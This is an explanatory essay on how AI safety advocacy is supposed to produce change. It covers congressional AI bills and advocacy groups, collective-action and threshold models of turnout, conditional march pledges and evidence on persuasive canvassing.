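# How AI safety advocacy is meant to work: small coordinated actions and dramatic campaigns

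## What the disagreement is about

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it. Many advocates want to pause development of the most capable systems until their makers meet stated safety conditions. Others ask for less, such as mandatory testing or disclosure.

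People who agree about the danger disagree about what an ordinary citizen should do. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that very large numbers of people should take small actions: telling friends and colleagues what worries them, posting their views online, and writing to and visiting their representatives. Other campaigners march, blockade offices or go on hunger strike outside an AI company. Advocates of either approach have to explain how it would change a decision that matters.

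### A theory of change, step by step

Such an explanation is a theory of change: an explicit account of the steps by which an action should lead to a desired outcome. Take a woman in Ohio who emails her member of the House of Representatives in support of the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous AI model. For her email to make anyone safer, roughly this has to happen:

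1. A member of staff reads the email. (A filter may catch it first, or the office may send a stock reply and forget it.)
2. The staffer passes the message on, alone or as part of a tally. (Six emails about AI may not be worth mentioning in a week with six hundred about health care.)
3. The representative takes up the cause, or works harder for it. (He may agree already and do nothing more. His party's leaders or donors may want the opposite.)
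4. The bill's sponsors introduce it, a committee approves it and the House leadership schedules a vote. (Most bills die here.)
5. Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. (Amendments may remove the clause she cared about.)
6. Officials write the standards and hire people who can test the models. (This takes time, and AI companies will not stand still.)
7. The government enforces the law against a company that would rather not comply. (It may lack the will or the staff.)
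8. The rule actually lowers the risk. (The tests may miss the danger, or a developer abroad may build the same system.)

*AI safety advocacy*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit careers adviser where Wiblin works, says there are sometimes a dozen chances to kill a bill before it becomes law. Enforcement is easy to forget because campaigners tend to celebrate at step five, before it begins. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, gives the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has led to barely any strong enforcement against social media companies.

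The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the eight steps had a four in five chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about one time in six. If each had a one in two chance, it would succeed one time in 256. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the weakest step matters so much. Raising a step from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of the final outcome, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases that chance by an eighth.

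Much of the disagreement among advocates is about which step is weakest. Wiblin thinks it is salience, meaning how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, rather than which side they take. He argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few people treat it as a top concern, and politicians know this. *The current bottleneck* argues that the problem lies with the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, and sorts them into four levels: aware that serious people see a problem, convinced of it, actively working on it, and willing to accept political damage for it. It counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who had reached the top level. Someone who agrees with Wiblin will want millions of conversations, or a march large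 enough to lead the news, while someone who agrees with the essay will favour a few hundred well-prepared meetings.

In Congress, the trouble so far has come at steps four and five. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, proposals from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), though Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits such as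 the capacity to deceive humans. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). By 4 December, there were three more proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) considered serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored the July original, has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits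 on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of these proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Small acts and dramatic campaigns

A small coordinated action is an easy, low-risk act, such as sending an email or having a conversation, that organisers ask many people to take for the same purpose. A dramatic campaign is a demanding or conspicuous act, or a series of them, that organisers design to attract public attention. These are the ends of a scale that combines how much the participant gives up, how visible the act is and how much legal risk it carries. The three do not always rise together. For example, a researcher who resigns in public gives up a salary but breaks no law, while someone who sits down in a company's doorway may lose only an afternoon but could be arrested.

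Marches fall between small coordinated actions and dramatic campaigns. Each marcher gives up a few hours and, if the organisers have a permit, runs little legal risk, yet ten thousand marchers are hard to ignore. The national walkout of 20 October 2026 was an action of this kind. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited people to sign a petition, which takes a minute, or to join the walkout at the nearest site. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that protesters rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that day, calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for regulation by Congress.

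A single group can also take actions across much of the scale from small to dramatic. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise". The suggested actions range from talking to family at Thanksgiving to ringing bells outside AI laboratories.

### Inside and outside games

Advocates also distinguish between working for change within institutions (the inside game) and putting pressure on them from outside (the outside game). Safety researchers at AI companies and advisers who draft clauses for senators play the inside game. Petitions, boycotts and protests belong to the outside game. This distinction is separate from the one between small and dramatic actions. The email from Ohio is a small act of outside pressure, and a quiet career inside an AI company can require far more sacrifice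 than a day of marching.

The field began almost entirely with the inside game. Until ChatGPT was released in late 2022, most voters and politicians regarded an AI takeover as science fiction, so there was hardly any public concern to organise. A few technically minded people could still do research, take jobs at the companies or talk to officials. They also tended to like research, and the field's preference for it lasted. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The paper attributes this to status and funding, since a failed research project wastes some effort, while funders fear that a failed campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

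That fear is reasonable, because lawmakers and their staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can damage other groups' access or credibility. Defenders of the outside game reply that insiders who depend on AI companies for salaries or access to models are poorly placed to oppose them. They add that a loud movement can make a moderate request look like a safe compromise. This is an example of what social scientists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most extreme members change the level of support for its moderates. The effect can also be harmful, since a stunt that disgusts the public can hurt the moderates too.

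Opinion within the field has moved towards advocacy. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI safety leaders named it the most under-resourced area relative to its importance. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, goes further and calls grassroots work arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency. Gates founded a grassroots group, so this claim deserves somewhat less weight.

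### The groups and what they ask for

The most demanding groups want AI development to stop. PauseAI, which describes itself as the only organisation building a social movement on this issue across continents, wants a worldwide pause. ControlAI, a nonprofit in Britain and the United States, wants a prohibition on developing superintelligence and has drafted bills for both countries. Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent ban and has used civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley worked for about two decades on the technical problem of controlling AI, grew pessimistic about solving it in time, and now argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence.

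The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, now promotes the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration, available on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, focuses on narrower legal safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, when OpenAI tried to change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, Encode briefed the state attorneys general who were investigating and filed a brief in court.

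Newer groups start from complaints that many more people share. Irreplaceable demands "a say, a stake and a slowdown", and talks about jobs, children and electricity bills alongside existential risk. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for recruiting in 2026, assembling a coalition in 2027, pressing every candidate in 2028, pushing a new president and Congress in 2029, and having binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, now runs it. The group is recruiting volunteer leaders in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. It wants the winner of the 2028 election to act on AI safeguards in early 2029, and eventually wants a verifiable international agreement against building AI that people cannot control. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* uses popular video creators to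 gather signatures for a global slowdown.

These timetables are a weakness if the danger comes early. Gates believes there is only a short time in which AI can be slowed, and wants new money to arrive within weeks. A campaign aimed at a president who takes office in January 2029 depends on it still being possible to slow AI then. Humans in Control concede part of this. Their list of ways to fail includes in-person organising that grows too slowly for the 2028 race, and volunteers who care about present harms but not about loss of control.

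### PauseAI's theory of change

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is a useful example because it spells out reasoning that most groups leave partly implicit. PauseAI wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". It thinks the obstacles are the race between companies and between countries, a general failure to see how quickly AI is improving, and the difficulty people have in taking in how bad the outcome could be. It does not think the problem is a lack of worried experts or public support.

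Because of the race, PauseAI does not expect any country to stop alone, and it sees two routes to an international pause. One is a treaty that a small group of countries would start at a summit and others would join. The other is a halt in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies the lithography machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI reasons that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. It pursues both routes by recruiting members, protesting, lobbying through volunteers and informing the public. The protests also bring in recruits.

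The early links are plausible, and anyone can check them by counting members, news stories and meetings. The later links matter more but have less support. All four activities work mainly on awareness and pressure, yet PauseAI grants that politicians who fully understood the risk might still refuse to slow down because of the economic and strategic rewards. The treaty is meant to solve that problem, but politicians would first have to want it. PauseAI's precedents, the bans on blinding laser weapons and on the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, are only partly encouraging. Armies had not come to rely on blinding lasers, and industry could develop substitutes for CFCs, but there is no comparable substitute for being first to superintelligence. The supply-chain route is also incomplete, because a halt at ASML or TSMC would cut off new chips but leave existing data centres running.

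PauseAI says that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is relatively new. That premise may be going out of date, since each further protest makes the subject less new.

### Why credit is hard to assign

If Congress passes one of the December bills in 2027, several of these groups will have lobbied for it, and each will have a story about how it made the difference. Donors and volunteers need to know the counterfactual effect of a group's work, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

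The defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 shows how hard it is to measure one group's effect. According to 80,000 Hours, child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups all fought the proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Perhaps it would still have failed if any single group had stayed out. In that case, each group had a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they may have decided the outcome. The margin does little to settle this, because senators often join the winning side once it is clear.

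Credit can also be overcounted. If a bill passes only because three groups all pushed for it, each can correctly claim that it would have failed without them, so the credit adds up to 300%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Three interchangeable groups then get a third of the credit each, whether success required all three or any two. This divides credit fairly, but a donor can't use it to predict what would happen if she stopped funding one group. The bill would fail if all three groups were needed, but would still pass if any two were enough.

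Groups also tend to campaign when the public is already alarmed. The December bills followed a summer of AI incidents, the October walkout (which had 18 partner organisations) and the midterm elections. Comparing Congress before and after the walkout would therefore credit the marchers with the effects of everything else that happened that autumn. Most of the summaries in Gates's round-up come from the organisations themselves, and nobody has independently verified the claims, so these reports don't settle much either.

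Researchers can get better evidence on single steps of the chain. They can randomly choose which legislators receive calls, then compare votes. They can also look for natural experiments, in which an accident, such as rain on the day of a march, substitutes for random assignment. Neither method works for the last steps, because there will be at most one first treaty on superintelligence and no comparison case without the campaign.

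## How the effect of an action changes with the number of people who take it

Marches and campaigns that ask for small acts both rely on many people taking part. The total effect rarely grows in proportion to the number of people who join, and organisers need some idea of how it does grow to decide sensibly how many people to recruit and where to send them.

### Four shapes

Let n be the number of people who take part and E(n) their total effect, measured by the campaign's goal, such as the number of people persuaded or votes changed. Four simple formulas cover most of how advocates think E(n) depends on n.

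In the proportional case, E(n) = an, where a is the effect of one person. If each volunteer persuades one person every five evenings of conversation, 50 volunteers persuade ten people in an evening and 5,000 persuade a thousand. The effect stays proportional only while the volunteers keep finding new people to talk to.

When returns diminish, a reasonable formula for the effect of n people is E(n) = A(1 − e^(−n/k)), where A is the maximum effect and a larger k means returns diminish more slowly. With k = 100, the first 100 people achieve 63% of the maximum, the next 100 add only 23 percentage points, and the third 100 add fewer than nine. Emails to a single congressional office probably have diminishing returns like these, because a staffer learns little from the five-hundredth copy of a message.

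With a threshold, E(n) = 0 for any n below some number T, and E(n) = B once n reaches T. The discharge petition in the House of Representatives is an exact example. It forces a bill out of committee and on to the floor if 218 members sign, but with 217 signatures the bill stays in committee. The threshold for a march is blurrier, and nobody knows where it lies.

Finally, participation can spread from person to person. If each recruit brings in R others on average, one recruit eventually leads to a total of 1 + R + R² + … people, counting the first. This sum equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. The total is two people when R is 0.5, five when R is 0.8 and ten when R is 0.9, so a small increase in R adds the most people when R is already close to 1. If R is 1 or higher, the group keeps growing until it runs short of people to recruit.

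*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months, and treats this as evidence that a large movement is viable. At that pace, attendance would more than triple in a year and grow a thousandfold in just under six years. But small groups often grow fast while recruiting people who were already worried, and news about AI, rather than recruiting, may explain some of the increase.

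The best way to distribute volunteers depends heavily on the shape. Suppose there are 1,000 volunteers and ten congressional offices. If returns diminish with k = 100, sending 100 volunteers to each office achieves 63% of the maximum in all ten, while sending everyone to one office achieves almost 100% there and nothing elsewhere. If each office instead has a threshold of 500, spreading the volunteers evenly achieves nothing, while sending 500 to each of two offices wins both. Real actions can also combine shapes. Emails, for example, may have no effect until there are enough to be worth tallying, then a growing effect that eventually levels off.

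### Free riders

Even when a large turnout would achieve a lot, each person has a reason to leave it to others. The economist Mancur Olson set out this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safer world benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose a law to slow AI is worth $10,000 to each of ten million people, and one more marcher raises its chance of passing by one in a million. Her expected gain is one cent, and the train to Washington costs $50. If everyone reasons this way, nobody marches, and together they lose a law worth $100 billion to them.

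Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. AI policy fits that pattern fairly closely, because a handful of companies have billions of dollars at stake in the rules, while the rest of the population faces a risk that everyone shares. Olson thought large groups could overcome this disadvantage with selective incentives, which are benefits that only participants receive. For a volunteer group, these might be friendship, status or an enjoyable evening out.

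Olson's argument is much weaker for people who care about others. A marcher who counts the benefit to all ten million people should value her one-in-a-million contribution at $100,000, far more than her train fare. Most people are neither purely selfish nor perfectly altruistic, and millions of them do vote and march, so the argument can't fully explain their behavior. But it does explain why far fewer people usually turn out for a cause than agree with it.

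### What turnout tells a leader

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann offered a reason why even self-interested people might protest in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). She treated protest as a way of informing a leader, which means it can work without threatening anyone. Citizens each know something about how well a policy is working, but the leader does not know how widespread the dissatisfaction is. Each citizen has to give something up to take part. The leader observes how many people turn up, discounts the extremists who would have come anyway, and changes the policy if enough other people came.

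In this model, a more demanding action is stronger evidence of deep concern because fewer half-hearted people will take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one constituent in ten is deeply worried about AI and the others are mildly worried. An email takes a minute, and 20% of the deeply worried send one, as do 5% of the rest. A march takes a whole day, and attracts 5% of the deeply worried but only 0.1% of the rest. Deeply worried constituents then send about 31% of the emails and make up about 85% of the marchers.

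The most demanding action is not necessarily the best, because a leader wants to know how many people are dissatisfied, and a hunger striker mainly shows the depth of his own conviction. If 2,000 committed activists attend every protest, only 100 people in a crowd of 2,100 give the leader new information. By this reasoning, a protest is most informative when it takes enough effort to keep out people who barely care but is easy enough for moderates to join. Three hundred retired teachers who have never protested before should worry a senator more than 300 regular PauseAI volunteers.

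Lohmann later applied the idea to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989. There, other citizens also learned from the size of each week's crowd how many of their neighbours were willing to oppose the East German government.

### Cascades and hidden support

If people decide whether to join by watching how many others have joined, tiny differences between groups can produce very different crowds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), showed this with an imaginary riot. A person's threshold, in his model, is the number of others who must join before that person will. (This is a threshold for one individual's decision, whereas T above was the number of people at which a whole action starts to work.)

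Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

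The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined by now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined one step later. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

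Chance plays a large part too. In a big city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, a random crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, and a further 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody willing to go second. More than half of such crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter. On this account, if few people join an AI walkout at one company, that is rather weak evidence about how many employees support it.

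People also give more weight to those they know. Granovetter describes someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of them, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. This is a reason for campaigns to ask existing members to bring friends instead of advertising to strangers.

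The model may be so fragile partly because it assumes that people know their exact thresholds and never act out of character. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated the same process but let people occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. In groups of 100 at the critical spread of 12.2, nearly everyone joined in only a quarter of runs when thresholds were exact. With the small errors, everyone joined within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

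Macy and Evtushenko conclude from this that the organiser of a small group should make sure the instigators show up, while the organiser of a large one can concentrate on raising general enthusiasm. This advice is sensible, but it is based on simulations, and a real walkout also has managers who can threaten people's jobs.

Such threats can lead people to hide their support as well as reduce turnout. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public to avoid the consequences of being honest. If many people do this, a government can look secure until a few dissenters speak, others find it safer to join them, and the apparent consensus collapses. Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions in Iran in 1979 and eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

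Most members of the public have little reason to hide their worries about AI, and Wiblin's argument relies on polls in which large majorities express them. Hidden support is more likely among employees of AI companies and politicians who fear a well-funded opponent. A few public resignations or speeches might lead many of them to state their support openly. But hidden preferences are hard to measure, so a campaigner can always claim that silent supporters are about to appear.

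Laboratory evidence gives these models some support. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes small experimental societies in which participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, but breaking it carried a penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the societies. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept norms that had become harmful to them. The first people to break the norm tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

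### Committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on how large a determined minority has to be to change what everyone else does. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Players won ten cents if their names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. They saw only their own choices and their partners', yet every group soon settled on a single name.

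The researchers then had confederates (people secretly working for them) in each group start using the same new name in every round. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with between 25% and 31%, most of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

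This is good evidence that a tipping point can exist, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority and changed little else, but it is poor evidence that 25% is the right number for politics. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect it to be universal. In the computer model in their *Supplementary Materials*, the minority has to be a little over 10% of the group if people remember only their last four interactions, and about 40% if they remember the last 100. Less than 10% is enough when people like the new convention twice as much as the old one. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game between AI language models in which the minimum size of the committed group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on how strongly it favoured one of the names.

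Naming a face also differs from regulating AI in ways that adjusting the model can't fix. Every player wanted to match the others, and nobody cared which name won. The confederates faced no equally stubborn group defending the old name, whereas AI companies employ lobbyists. The confederates also never got bored or changed their minds. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and campaigners could not realistically recruit that many if all of them had to be that committed. The 3.5% rule, which some campaigners quote as a much lower threshold, concerns active participation in mass movements against governments.

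### What one more person can expect to add

Nobody knows where the political thresholds lie, but several philosophers have argued that a single person's contribution, such as an email or a place in a march, can still matter. They make this argument mainly in discussions of whether one person's choice to buy meat matters. Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference* (2011), considers a shopper buying a chicken. The butcher does not order a new chicken for every sale, but there must be some number T such that every Tth sale leads him to order T more. The shopper doesn't know T, and has a 1 in T chance of making the sale that triggers the order. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore 1/T times T, or one chicken, whatever T is.

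The same reasoning applies to a campaign with a single threshold, as long as the person knows little enough about where it lies. If n others are already taking part, one more person makes a difference only if the threshold is exactly n + 1. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N, and reaching it produces a benefit B. The newcomer then has a 1 in N chance of securing B, so her expected effect is B/N. The average effect is also B/N, because n people have an n/N chance of reaching the threshold, and dividing the expected benefit among them gives B/N each. If N is a million, the newcomer has the same one-in-a-million chance as the marcher in the earlier example.

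Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to be sure they are far from a threshold. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One extra sale matters only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt. The expected effect would equal one additional shirt if the chance of this were 1 in 5,000, but the chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (an assumption added here for illustration), it is about 1 in 80 billion.

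Budolfson is right that logic alone cannot guarantee that each person has the average effect. But the same arithmetic can put a person's effect above the average. Suppose Congress would act if 100,000 people marched. If the organisers expect 5,000, with a standard deviation of 500, one more marcher has practically no chance of being decisive. If they expect 100,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000, her chance is about 1 in 25,000, which is four times the 1 in 100,000 that an equal share of the credit for a march of that size would give her.

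Advocacy can resemble either case, depending on the action. A congressional office that tallies calls and mentions an issue whenever it gets enough of them is like Kagan's butcher, with many small thresholds that a caller could plausibly trigger. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate and has 20 is more like Richard's T-shirt business. Even then, a small march may recruit people or get into a local newspaper without reaching the large threshold.

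*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies to Budolfson that whatever makes one person ineffective may make a small group ineffective too, so we should ask how many people would have to cooperate to have a good chance of crossing the next threshold. In Richard's case, 2,000 extra customers would almost certainly change nothing, since sales would reach only about 17,000. With 3,500 extra customers, sales would probably pass 18,000 and Richard would print 5,000 more shirts. Someone might reasonably refuse to act alone but be eager to act as one of the 3,500 if she were confident that the others would take part.

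### Pledges that bind only if others sign

An assurance contract can provide that confidence. Each person promises to act only if a stated number of others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, collecting money from backers only if a project reaches its target. The contract removes the fear of being one of the few who act, but people may still be tempted to let others do the work. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the target is missed, so people benefit from signing whether or not it is met.

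The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is trying an assurance contract for a march in Washington to demand an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. People pledge to attend, and the march will happen only if 100,000 do so. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, sets out the terms. Once there are 100,000 pledges, the organisers will set a date and aim to give at least a month's notice, unless an emergency caused the pledges to reach that number. There is no deadline, and the organisers accept that reaching the target may take years. They say they will put their efforts into other strategies if they don't reach it.

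On 31 May 2026, the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the 100,000 target. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates without pledging. To reach the target through recruiting alone, each person who signed, including each new recruit, would have to bring in an average of 0.99 others. If the average were 0.9, the total would stop at about 10,600.

The page's designer explained the reasoning in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, when the count was 711. The designer thought that visitors would start to believe the march might happen once the count reached about 1,000, which would make sign-ups more likely to snowball. A conditional pledge also carries little risk. If few people sign, the organisers have lost a web page and some time, but have avoided an embarrassingly small crowd in front of Congress.

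In the comments, one reader urged a target of 10,000 instead, arguing that a march that size would attract attention and supporters, so the next might draw 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. The designer at first replied that marches of 10,000 would achieve approximately nothing, then withdrew that and argued that reaching 10,000 would take much the same work as reaching 100,000, including favours from famous people whom the designer did not want to ask twice. Would-be marchers might also tire of repeated requests.

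They disagreed about how a march's effect grows with its size. The designer's plan makes sense if there is a high threshold and small marches do little to bring it closer. If marches attract more participants to the next one, a smaller march is a better first step, and waiting for 100,000 pledges loses the recruits it would have brought in. With the count at 1% of the target, the case for some smaller marches looks fairly strong, especially as other groups are already holding them. Another commenter suggested separate, lower targets for individual cities, which would let organisers test their local support without giving up on Washington.

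The pledge also gives less assurance than its wording suggests. MIRI tells people they can be sure their presence will count, but signing requires no deposit and nobody can enforce the promise. One commenter on the designer's post said that, even with 30 days' notice, attending would be feasible on fewer than half of all days. The designer expected many signers to mean only that they would make a good-faith effort to come. If half of the signers came, a march advertised as 100,000 people would have 50,000. The organisers could reduce the gap by announcing a provisional date or asking people to confirm once the target was close.

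Campaigners have asked AI companies to make a similar conditional promise. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a protest in San Francisco that July, which went from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The marchers wanted the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Under this condition, no company would have to pause alone and fall behind. But a chief executive who is confident that a rival will refuse can sign with little risk of having to pause, so signing is weak evidence of willingness to do so. A single refusal would also release all the other labs from their commitments.

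Treaties often set a threshold short of unanimity for taking effect. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, was to take effect once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption. An agreement to pause AI could have a similar clause based on computing power. Choosing the threshold would be harder than it was for CFCs, because one well-equipped country outside the agreement might be able to build the system the others had agreed not to build.

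## Persuading people one at a time

Talking to someone about AI risk needs no money, permit or organisation, which is why lists of things to do about AI often begin with it. Its advocates say that conversation convinces people who had never thought about the danger, and that it makes the subject easier to raise, so people who already worry begin to say so.

The second claim is that each person who speaks plainly about the danger makes it a little less awkward for the next. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about jobs. Advocates of conversation think this sort of evasion is common, and that policymakers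 who are privately afraid keep quiet because they don't want to sound alarmist.

The recommended approach is fairly gentle. Someone might ask a friend whether she has tried the latest chatbots, invite her to test one on a hard problem from her job, or warn her about scammers who use AI to impersonate relatives, and then ask what she thinks. For this to affect policy, the friend has to become more concerned or more willing to say so, the change has to last, and she has to tell other people or act herself. Researchers have tested most of these steps, though usually on topics other than AI.

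### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The strongest evidence that one conversation can have a lasting effect comes from Miami-Dade County, which passed a law in December 2014 protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two LGBT organisations feared a backlash, so they sent canvassers door to door. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested whether the visits worked.

The canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience with what transgender people go through. The conversation lasted about ten minutes.

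To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 1,825 voters through what looked like an unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned half to this conversation and half to one about recycling. People who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't, and the recycling visits let the researchers compare only people who had opened the door. 501 voters did so, and the researchers surveyed them three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

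Voters who had the ten-minute conversation about transgender people rated transgender people about ten points more warmly than voters who didn't, on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. This was a large change. Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The two groups of voters still differed after three months. The visits worked on both Democrats and Republicans, and first-time canvassers were effective too.

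The effect on support for the law was less clear. The first two surveys showed no difference between the groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", and added a definition to the question. In the six-week survey, the voters who had discussed the issue were 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale, and the gap was still 0.30 points at three months. The researchers had registered their reasoning before the six-week survey, which makes it less likely that they were just looking for a good result.

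It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. The Miami voters could draw on memories of being treated unfairly, but nobody has a comparable memory of losing control of a superintelligence. Broockman and Kalla could not tell which parts of the conversation had the effect, and they left open whether it would reduce prejudice against other groups, let alone change a forecast about technology. Campaigners can copy the questions and the patient listening, but they would be guessing that these were responsible.

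### Why election canvassing does much less

The same two researchers were far less hopeful about elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then ran nine more with a national canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections is zero. For contact in the two months before election day, their best guess from the 40 earlier experiments is that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175. At one in 800, a volunteer who spoke to 20 voters an evening would win about one vote every 40 evenings.

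When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, support rose by about two percentage points on average. The increase had disappeared in later measurements. Contact worked better in ballot measure campaigns, where it moved the vote by about three points.

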